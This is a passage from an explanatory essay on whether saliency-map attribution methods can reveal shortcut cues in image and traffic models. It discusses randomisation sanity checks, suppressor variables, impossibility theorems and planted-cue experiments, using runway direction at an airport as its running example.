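A defender of the 2018 result can reply that the failure still matters wherever it occurs. Even if guided backpropagation performs well on half-digits, the X-ray maps could not help anyone check the age-estimating network. Airport analysts would therefore do better to run the test on their own model and images than to choose from a published list of methods that passed it.

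### Noise and the order of the layers

Binder and colleagues agreed that a map should change when the weights do, but objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change. In 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the patches that each method scored highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were substantially better at finding influential patches than input gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the weight randomisation test.

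One reason is that noise improves a method's result. In the structural similarity formula, the covariance $c_{AB}$ is close to zero when two patches are unrelated, so an attribution method that returned fresh random noise every time would have a similarity near zero, which is almost the best possible result. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps them in the weight randomisation test without making them more faithful.

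The other reason is the order of randomisation. The cascade starts at the output, so the lower layers stay as trained for most of it. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, randomising the layers above them can't restore its influence, and a faithful map should give it a low score both before and after randomisation. Pixels that produce large activations are also likely to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain equally many activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the smaller activations then have at most about a 3% chance of matching the larger ones' positive contribution to a unit with random weights. On a traffic image, the aircraft are likely to produce the large activations and the empty background the small ones.

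Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, its class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay similar, because the network has not changed much.

Binder and colleagues' occlusion experiment is also an imperfect standard. They point out that blurring patches makes an image partly implausible, and that replacing the patches another way would give different results. The discrepancy shows that the two kinds of test measure different things, but it alone doesn't show which ranking is closer to the truth.

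### Object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a noise-averaged version of each to the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, and ran the weight test on 15 photographs.

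Their paper reaches two different conclusions about the tests. According to the discussion of results, all the methods pass because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the structural similarity all changed. According to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights, and Faster R-CNN's maps show a checkerboard pattern that persists when the weights are random. The two sections seem to differ on how much change counts as a pass. The team also scored sensitivity visually, with higher scores meaning greater sensitivity. Every method scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, while guided backpropagation scored 1 on Faster R-CNN.

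The study does show that a pass applies only to the combination of method and network tested. Guided backpropagation modifies gradients at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network it behaves like plain gradients. For the label test, the team used one SSD detector trained on images of marine debris, and no method failed. However, how much the maps changed varied between object classes, and the team suggests testing each class separately. In a traffic model, it would make sense to test each runway direction separately.

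### Revised tests and current advice

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the weight tests in response to these criticisms. They first checked whether the order in which layers are randomised matters. Randomising a single layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance, whether they started from the output or the input. But the maps changed faster when they started from the input, including guided backpropagation maps, which had barely changed when they started from the output.

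Their Smooth test reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image, for both the trained and the randomised network, and then comparing the averages. Gradient-based methods lost some of their advantage, but the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

Their Efficient test drops the pairwise comparison. It sorts the scores in a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are evenly spread:

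$$\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{result} = \frac{\xi_{\text{randomised}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. A fully randomised network has no useful information to explain, so the entropy of a faithful map should rise.

All the attribution methods that Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some extent under randomisation, so all of them passed on a simple pass-or-fail basis. However, they all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best. In some settings, random scores outranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The team also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. No version scored above 0.74, and the original weight randomisation test did not come first in any of 16 combinations of data, network and methods, though several margins were small.

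The advice of Binder and Hedström and their colleagues leads to a fairly simple weight test. The analyst compares maps from the trained network with maps from a fully randomised one, keeping the signs of the scores where they carry meaning and dividing each map by its root-mean-square score to remove differences in scale. Each method passes or fails, and the analyst does not use the result to rank those that pass. If the effect of individual layers matters, the cascade should start from the input.

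An alternative is to build the map into the network. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) modified the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and normally mixes information between them by attention. They restricted the mixing so that each class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches, which the map displays. Because the network calculates these contributions from its weights, the map should change when the weights do. They judged the quality of the maps with a different kind of test, adding or removing regions of the image in order of their scores and recording how the predicted class's probability changed.

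### Two linear models that both pass

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the weight test with a linear function of two inputs. Suppose the inputs are the number of aircraft in the queue, $q$, and the runway direction, $d$, which is 1 when traffic flows west and 0 when it flows east. Two models predict delay in minutes:

$$f_{\text{queue}} = 2q \qquad\qquad f_{\text{direction}} = 12d$$

With six aircraft waiting and traffic flowing west, both models predict 12 minutes. The table gives the scores for queue and direction, in that order. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero for both inputs. The random weights are one possible draw.

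| Model | Input gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Queue model | (2, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Direction model | (0, 12) | (0, 12) |
| Either model with random weights | (−0.7, 0.4) | (−4.2, 0.4) |

(For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the input's distance from the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of one half, apparently a slip, since the scores would then add up to only half the change in the output.)

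Randomising the weights changes both models' scores, so both attribution methods pass on each model. They also pass the label test. Shuffled delays have no relation to queue or direction, so with enough data a linear model fitted to them would have weights near zero and predict roughly the average delay. Its scores would be close to (0, 0), unlike those of either original model.

The direction model passes because neither test uses information about which input a model should rely on. A pass is evidence about the attribution method, and testing the queue model or the direction model provides that evidence equally well.

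Passing the tests does not establish that a map is faithful either. Suppose a faulty program computes the gradients correctly but prints them in the wrong order. It would report (0, 2) for the queue model and (12, 0) for the direction model, crediting the wrong input both times. It would still pass, because its output would change when the weights were randomised. A program that printed the input values, (6, 1), whatever the weights were would fail, and an analyst would be right to discard it. An analyst can therefore use the tests to rule out an attribution method, but not to show that a model does not rely on a confound.

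### Running the tests on a traffic image

Yona and Greenfeld's explanation for the digits applies even more strongly to traffic images, where a few aircraft stand out against an empty background. For example, a LaGuardia grid of 20 by 33 cells might have ten of its 660 cells occupied. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the other 650 cells a score of zero, whatever the weights are. If an analyst takes absolute values and computes the rank correlation over the whole grid, these shared zeros keep the result above 0.999 even when randomisation exactly reverses the ranking of the ten aircraft.

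Structural similarity has the same weakness, because a patch that is blank in both maps scores a perfect 1. The Efficient test doesn't solve the problem either, because with 650 identical scores the entropy cannot exceed about 0.11 on a scale that runs to 4.6, and the result depends on how ten numbers happen to fall into bins.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $(x_i - b_i)$, the source of these zeros, as they randomised an Inception network. Without the multiplier, structural similarity was almost halved, while signed rank correlation fell to near zero in both cases. In the label test on digits, the maps without the multiplier kept almost no trace of the digit. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the two versions. For traffic,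 leaving out the multiplier also helps because empty cells can then receive a score, including those at an unused runway end.

Even without the multiplier, the gradients of an untrained network can outline an aircraft. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer and a 3 by 3 filter, and found that the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across empty tarmac, so the gradient is constant there, but both change next to an aircraft.

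Grad-CAM may do something similar. Random filters also respond differently to aircraft and to empty cells, so in some random draws the map would be bright wherever aircraft gather. The LaGuardia team was reassured by heatmaps that moved with the departures, and testing a randomised network would show how much of that movement occurs without training. The test could also show whether the trained network's map distinguishes departures from arrivals more consistently than the random ones do.

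A weight test for traffic images could run as follows:

1. Choose snapshots from both runway directions, with short and long queues in each.
2. Randomise every layer, and repeat with about ten sets of random weights. One draw can mislead, because a random network may happen to give all the aircraft the same sign as the trained one did.
3. Compute signed scores without the input multiplier.
4. Calculate the rank correlation separately for occupied and empty cells, so that the difference between the two groups cannot inflate it.
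5. Train the network a second time from a different random start, and compare the maps of the two trained networks in the same way.

The second trained network gives a baseline for the comparison with the random one. If the two trained networks' maps correlate at 0.7 over the occupied cells, and the trained and random networks' maps correlate at 0.1, the map clearly depends on training. If both correlations are about 0.6, the map probably reflects the layout of the aircraft more than anything the network has learned. Grad-CAM's coarse map blends occupied and empty cells, so its comparison has to use the grid before enlargement and has less statistical power.

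The label test also needs adjusting, because consecutive snapshots are nearly identical and a network will struggle to memorise different random delays for almost the same picture. Keeping one snapshot an hour makes this easier. The analyst should also shuffle delays across the whole record, because shuffling within a single morning would preserve much of the link between runway direction and delay.

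For a more pointed comparison at the invented airport, the analyst could shuffle the labels of the 500 westward hours among themselves, and do the same for the 500 eastward hours. The labels would still mark 400 westward and 100 eastward hours as congested, but within each direction they would be unrelated to the queue. The best rule a network could learn from these labels is the direction rule, which is 80% accurate. The analyst would stop training once accuracy on held-out hours levelled off, before the network began to memorise the labels.

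This network and the original both respond to aircraft, so a resemblance between their maps can't be explained by one of them being untrained. If the maps look alike, the original network may be using the direction rule, or the attribution method may not distinguish that rule from counting the queue. In either case, the original maps are no evidence against a shortcut. If the maps differ by more than those from two ordinary training runs, the original network has probably learned something besides the direction, though it may still be using the direction.

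## Why a correct map can still mislead about a confound

A saliency map can mislead an analyst about runway direction even if the attribution method passes every randomisation test and its code has no errors. Each score describes one pixel or patch, while reversing the direction changes most of the image at once. The score also shows only a location, so the analyst has to guess what the model extracts from it.

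### An input that cancels out

Suppose a model receives two numbers, the runway direction and a count of aircraft near the runway end. The count equals the true queue length $q$ plus an error $d$ that depends on the direction. When traffic flows west, the count includes one arrival by mistake ($d = 1$), and when traffic flows east, it misses one departure ($d = -1$).

$$x_1 = q + d \qquad\qquad x_2 = d \qquad\qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = q$$

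The model recovers the queue exactly, but its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a map of absolute values gives the two inputs equal importance. With three aircraft waiting and traffic flowing west, the inputs are 4 and 1 and the output is 3. If the direction reverses, the inputs become 2 and −1, and the output is still 3. The model does not rely on runway direction, so an analyst who takes the −1 in the gradient as evidence that it does is wrong.

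The slope of −1 is correct for $x_2$ alone. If $x_2$ rose by 1 while $x_1$ stayed the same, the output would fall by 1. Real traffic never produces that change, because the direction moves both inputs together. When both rise by 1, the slopes cancel and the output does not change: $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target (as long as queues are equally long in both directions), but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. They suggest that lighting and weather can also act as suppressors in images.

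The size of the score doesn't help identify a suppressor. If the direction shifted the count by three aircraft instead of one, the correct model would be $x_1 - 3x_2$, and the direction would have three times the score of the input that contains the queue.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that common methods give in a similar two-input problem. Input gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and the usual form of SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. (Their printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the correct score is generally non-zero too.) In the queue example, integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives scores of $(4, -1)$ when traffic flows west and $(2, 1)$ when it flows east. The direction appears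 to lower the prediction when traffic flows west and raise it when traffic flows east, although the prediction is 3 both times.

A deletion test would seem to confirm the mistaken conclusion that the direction matters, because setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to $q + d$, which is wrong by one aircraft in every snapshot. The score is also not a defect under the usual axioms. One axiom listed by Wang and colleagues requires a non-zero score for any input whose modification changes the prediction, and modifying $x_2$ alone changes it.

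### Using the data to correct the score

Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output across the data. If queue and direction are independent, the covariance of $x_2$ with $f$ is zero, and $x_1$ gets all the credit. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to models that are not linear. In their test case, two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ reach the model mixed with a disturbance $d$:

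$$x_1 = s_1 + d \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d \qquad x_3 = d \qquad f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

The slope with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so signals of 3 and 1 give a slope of 2 even though $x_3$ cancels out completely. PatternLocal fits a simple linear model around the case in question, then measures how each input varies with that model's output in nearby data. In simulation, it reduced the average score of $x_3$ almost to zero.

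This correction stops working when runway direction is a confound. Suppose the two directions are equally common and the average queue is six aircraft when traffic flows west and two when it flows east. The covariance between $d$ and $q$ is then $(6 - 2)/2 = 2$, so Pattern gives the direction a score of 2, even though the model is still $x_1 - x_2$ and still returns the queue exactly. Pattern measures association with the output, and a perfect queue counter's output is associated with everything associated with the queue.

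Haufe and colleagues would not count this as an error. They propose that a non-zero score should at least indicate a statistical association with the target, and here the direction has one. That standard suits a scientist looking for variables related to delay, but not an analyst who wants to know whether the model's prediction would change if only the direction changed.

Methods that use only the model have the opposite problem. If $x_1$ were the number of aircraft joining a queue and $x_2$ the number leaving it, independently of each other, then the change in the queue's length, $x_1 - x_2$, would depend on both, with the same gradient of $(1, -1)$. As Haufe and colleagues argue, we cannot tell the two cases apart from the scores without knowing how the inputs are related. For the same reason, a map cannot show whether a highlighted direction cue is a shortcut or a correction.

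Nobody seems to know how often traffic models contain suppressors. Suppressors are plausible because a model has to use runway direction to tell departures from arrivals if it is to interpret queues correctly. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes the size of the effect in practice as hard to estimate and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

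### The place and the property

The reverse error is a map that looks operational when the model is reading the direction. At the invented airport, arrivals use the eastern approach only when traffic flows west. Let $n$ be the number of aircraft on that approach, and compare two models that predict delay in minutes:

$$f_{\text{count}} = 2n \qquad\qquad f_{\text{direction}} = 12\min(1, n)$$

The counting model adds two minutes to its prediction for each aircraft. The direction model predicts 12 minutes whenever any aircraft are present, however many there are.

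| | Counting model | Direction model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with six aircraft | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, each of the six aircraft | 2 | 2 |
| Occlusion of the whole approach | 12 | 12 |
| Input gradient at each aircraft | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction with three aircraft | 6 | 12 |

With an empty airfield as the reference, integrated gradients passes through images in which all six aircraft are partly present. The direction model's output reaches its full 12 minutes a sixth of the way along this path and stays there, so each aircraft gets an attribution of $12 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 2$ minutes. The two models' maps are identical, and both are correct, because the aircraft on the approach are the only evidence either model uses.

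The input gradients differ only because the direction model has saturated, and its blank map doesn't indicate the direction either. The last row of the table clearly separates the models, but it compares predictions for different traffic, not maps.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this limit as a difference between "where" and "what". Attribution methods show which parts of an image influence a model's output, but people have to guess which features the model uses there. On an approach path the guess is hard because the same pixels show both the spacing of the aircraft and the runway direction.

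### Cues spread over the whole image

A cue can also have no specific location in the image. Suppose a traffic image of 660 cells has a wind channel, which holds 1 in every cell when the wind favours westward flow and 0 otherwise. A model predicts 12 minutes times the average of that channel, plus half a minute for each queued aircraft. With westward flow and six aircraft queuing, it predicts 15 minutes, of which 12 come from the wind.

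Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives each wind cell a score of $12/660$, or about 0.018, and each queued aircraft 0.5. The scores correctly add up to 15, but on screen an aircraft is more than 27 times as bright as a wind cell. A viewer therefore sees a queue on an almost blank background, although the queue accounts for only a fifth of the prediction.

Adding up the scores in each channel would reveal the 12 minutes. This works only because the wind, unlike the arrangement of the aircraft, has its own channel.

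Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested a cue of this kind by changing the lightness of entire photographs. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, then trained networks to distinguish the two classes. The networks relied heavily on the cue. Given a random animal picture and a random vehicle picture, they ranked the two correctly with probability 0.97 when lightness was linked to class as in training, and 0.64 when the link was removed.

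Because lightness has no location, the team measured the share of importance that each method assigned to the lightness channel. For four of the five methods, the share rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture and was much the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The exception was deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation, which assigned more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks trained with the shortcut. So most of the methods did not reveal the shortcut even when lightness had its own channel, at least on ordinary photographs.

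Maps may also lead viewers to give too little weight to general properties that no pixel can display. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which people who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often when describing what a network used, while people without maps more often mentioned background and colour. A controller looking at a queue highlighted on a map could similarly overlook the wind.

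### An empty airport as the reference

The direction model above predicts 0 minutes for an empty airport, exactly as it does when traffic flows east, because in both cases no aircraft are on the eastern approach. An empty airport is therefore not the neutral reference it appears to be for integrated gradients or occlusion.

The table shows that model's integrated gradients scores for four references. Six aircraft occupy the same six cells of the eastern approach in every westward snapshot, and those cells are empty in every eastward snapshot.

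| Reference image | Scores for a westward snapshot | Scores for an eastward snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Empty airport | 2 on each of six aircraft | All zero |
| An eastward snapshot | 2 on each of six aircraft | All zero |
| A westward snapshot | All zero | −2 on each of six empty cells |
| Average of equal numbers of both | All zero | −2 on each of six empty cells |

With the empty airport as reference, the map for an eastward snapshot is completely blank, even though the prediction depends only on the direction. Occlusion with empty tarmac also produces a blank map, because removing aircraft from the western approach doesn't affect the prediction and the eastern approach is already empty.

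The average image fails in the opposite way, though it seems a fair compromise. Its six approach cells each hold 0.5, for a total of 3, and the model classifies any total of 1 or more as westward flow. The map for a westward snapshot is therefore blank.

These maps are all calculated correctly, but they explain different comparisons. One might show why the prediction differs from that for an empty airfield, and another why it differs from that for traffic in the other direction. An analyst concerned about runway direction needs the second comparison, using a reference from the opposite direction with a similar queue. Even then, the scores on the approach cells do not show whether the model is counting arrivals or recognising the direction.

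### What the impossibility results rule out

These examples use models chosen to make a point. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change from the reference prediction. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

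The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the small range of changes the analyst is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with a simple bent line outside it. Networks built from ReLU units usually meet this condition.

The analyst must decide from the map whether the prediction responds to small changes in the input. Specificity is the probability of clearing a model that does not respond, and sensitivity is the probability of catching one that does, each taken for the worst case among the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

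$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule for reading the map is guaranteed to catch 90% of the models that respond to a confound, it can be guaranteed to clear no more than 10% of those that don't. Flagging 90% of models at random would do equally well.

To see why, suppose three models predict delay in minutes from a single input, the headwind $w$, which is now 10 knots and has a reference value of 0. By completeness, each model $f$ gives $w$ a score of $f(10) - f(0)$.

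| Model | Score | Slope at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| $f = 5$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f = \lvert w - 5 \rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
| $f = \min(w, 5)$ | 5 | 0 |

The score depends on what the model does at the reference, far from the input being explained, and a flexible model can behave in any way there. A model can therefore score zero whether it ignores the wind or responds to every knot, and it can score 5 even if it no longer responds to wind at 10 knots.

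The gradient gets all three right, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always can for sufficiently small changes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) showed in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no saliency map can be complete and also depend only on the model's slope and intercept near the image, so an analyst has to choose between the two properties. Choosing the gradient helps little with runway direction, because reversing the traffic is a large change.

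The theorem describes the worst case, and trained models might not be that bad. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with how the networks' outputs changed when one input was varied at a time. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. However, the image test varied single pixels, and the scores might be more informative about large groups of pixels, which are what matter to an analyst studying runway direction.

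The assumptions also exclude some traffic inputs, such as pixels that are either occupied or empty. These have only two values, and the team expects the result to carry over only to inputs with more than a few, such as speed or heading. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM and occlusion because they are not complete in general, but that is not evidence that they work. For linear models, all the methods in the study correctly recover the response to each input, but the suppressor example shows that this can still mislead when inputs are correlated.

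*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, starts from the fact that equally accurate models can use correlated inputs differently. If every westward hour had six aircraft waiting and every eastward hour had none, a model that relied on the queue and a model that relied on runway direction would make identical predictions. A ranking of inputs that always put the queue first would be wrong about the direction model, and a ranking that was right about both would have to change from one model to the other. An analyst who retrains a network and gets a different map may therefore be seeing a real difference between the two networks.

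An analyst can still test for a dependence directly, by changing the model's input and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough random changes will eventually reveal any dependence, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can vary. In their ten-pixel example, a test using about 20,000 predictions detects a dependence more than 90% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so a random search over a whole traffic image is infeasible. But an analyst who suspects runway direction can skip the search and redraw the same traffic for the other direction.

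### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept all of this and reply that a map only has to suggest what to test. A well-known case recounted by Clark and colleagues supports them. Researchers studying a classifier of horses and cars saw a photographer's watermark highlighted in the maps, which led them to check the data and confirm that the watermark was much more common in one class. Haufe and colleagues report that some scientists similarly hope attribution methods will generate hypotheses for later experiments.

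Clark and colleagues object that the watermark might have scored highly anyway, because bright, sharp-edged objects get high scores whether or not a network uses them. This weakens the map as evidence of a shortcut, but the map is still almost as good a reason to test for one, since a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary test.

Missing a cue is worse than wrongly suspecting one, because no test follows. Maps are most likely to miss cues that have no location or that share their pixels with the operational pattern, and both are often true of runway direction. Anyone who works at an airport could also name this confound without seeing a map. If a map highlights a runway end, it is reasonable to test whether the model relies on direction, but a map that highlights only the queue does not justify skipping that test.

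## Experiments with a planted cue

To measure how often saliency maps miss a cue, experimenters need models whose reliance on that cue is already known. They can train one model on data in which they have planted the cue so that it predicts the label, and a second on data where the cue does not predict the label. They use both models' predictions to confirm that only the first relies on the cue, then check whether the saliency maps show which model does.

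Yona and Greenfeld did something similar by adding shapes, but anyone comparing the resulting saliency maps knew about the shapes. An analyst who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help such an analyst. Their three tasks were sorting children's hand X-rays into five stages of development, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and tied each cue to a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty images.

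The team measured reliance on a cue with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the model had assigned to a class other than the cue's, added the cue, and recorded the share of predictions that changed to the cue's class. If adding the tag changes 180 of 200 such predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

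They then computed maps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared the maps by structural similarity. Some comparisons used a reference map that marks only the cue.

| Measure | Maps compared | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model on images with the cue, against the reference map | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on images without the cue | Low |
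| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on images with the cue | Low |
| False alarm against reference | Normal model on images with the cue, against the reference map | Low |

The "cause for concern" measure represents the analyst who doesn't suspect the cue and happens to inspect only images without it. As a rule of thumb, the team treats similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays, with guided backpropagation separate because it behaved differently:

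| Measure | Tag, other three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, other three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against reference | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | Not given | Not given |

The maps were fairly good at marking the tag when the model relied on it, and the team reports similar findings for the stripes. The maps were poor at marking the blur. The blur results call for some caution because an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same known-cue comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

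The maps also tended to mark the tag when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the similarity between input gradients and the reference map was 0.71 for the spurious model and 0.76 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. Some of that similarity may come from shared blank background, because the reference map is blank outside the tag.

The team concludes that the maps don't reliably reveal a cue that nobody suspects. The figures support this most clearly for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the two models. The other methods' maps did change, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. But the published tables don't compare two normal models from separate training runs, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to the cue.

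Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other explanation methods. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied examples of them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur and showed nothing unusual when the user tested only medical concepts such as the wrist. The second method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It brought up tagged training images for the spurious model, but the user had to start from a tagged image and notice the tag.

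### Two hundred human reviewers

The same team asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

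| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when warned. The team takes this as evidence that saliency maps don't help people find spurious cues.

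People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal model's, whether or not they were warned, so the maps may have made them more cautious without persuading them to reject the model. However, a one-point difference is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating one point higher than the normal model's. This suggests that differences of this size can arise for reasons unrelated to the cue.

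### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure. They first objected to structural similarity. In a simple test with a planted stripe, they constructed ideal heatmaps, which marked the stripe only for the spurious model, and heatmaps of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, and the noise scored 0.965. Every heatmap scored at least 0.99 on the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures. An analyst could not tell from these scores that the noise contains no information.

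This seems to conflict with the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues found between random images, but the scale of the scores may explain the difference. If the scores in a map are much smaller than the constants in the structural similarity formula, the constants dominate and the computed similarity is high for almost any two maps.

The alternative is to train a classifier to do the reviewer's job:

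1. For each planted cue, train 100 spurious and 100 normal models from different random starts.
2. Compute explanations from 70 models of each type, and train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether its model is spurious.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using images it has not seen.

The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% means the explanations didn't help the classifier. In theory, the loss of a perfect classifier, measured in bits, would be $1 - D$, where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. $D$ is 0 when the sets have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The team's classifiers weren't accurate enough for that formula, so the team reports accuracy instead.

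The experiments used two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients maps. The "unrelated images" don't contain the cue and come from classes that it did not mark.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
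|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The maps therefore contained information about the cue, even on images unrelated to it. On the unrelated 3dshapes images, Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the cue that a person could have used.

A classifier can succeed where a person fails because it can combine many faint differences. Suppose a map has 100 cells, each with random variation of standard deviation 1, and a spurious model's scores are on average 0.2 higher in every cell. No single cell looks unusual. But if the variation is independent between cells, the average of the 100 cells has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two types of model differ by two standard deviations. A threshold halfway between them classifies a model correctly 84% of the time. Runway direction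 could produce small differences like these across many cells, since it affects most of the image.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Structural similarity measures how alike two maps are on average, while the classifier's accuracy measures whether any consistent difference separates the two groups. A consistent difference can be so small that it barely lowers the similarity and reviewers don't notice it.

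The classifier also has an advantage over the analyst because it learns from 70 correctly labelled spurious models that all rely on the same cue. The labels don't give the cue's location, but the examples let the classifier learn how the cue affects a saliency map. An analyst with one model and no suspicion of runway direction has no such examples.

The classifier may also be detecting something other than reliance on the cue. Planting a cue makes one class easier to learn, which could change the whole network and leave a recognisable mark on all its maps. The near-perfect scores on unrelated images are consistent with that explanation. Testing the classifier on a third set of models, trained with the cue but prevented from relying on it, would help to show whether it detects reliance or this broader change.

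### Known moments and channels in time series

Adebayo and colleagues studied still images and caution that their findings may not carry over to time series. Many traffic models use a sequence of snapshots, as at LaGuardia, so a saliency map has to highlight the right moment as well as the right place or channel.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 artificial datasets to test this. Each example has 50 channels and 50 time steps of random background. The team chose a block of channels and time steps, then added a constant to the block in one class and subtracted the same constant in the other. Only the block contains information about the class. They trained recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and applied ten attribution methods to the models that were more than 95% accurate.

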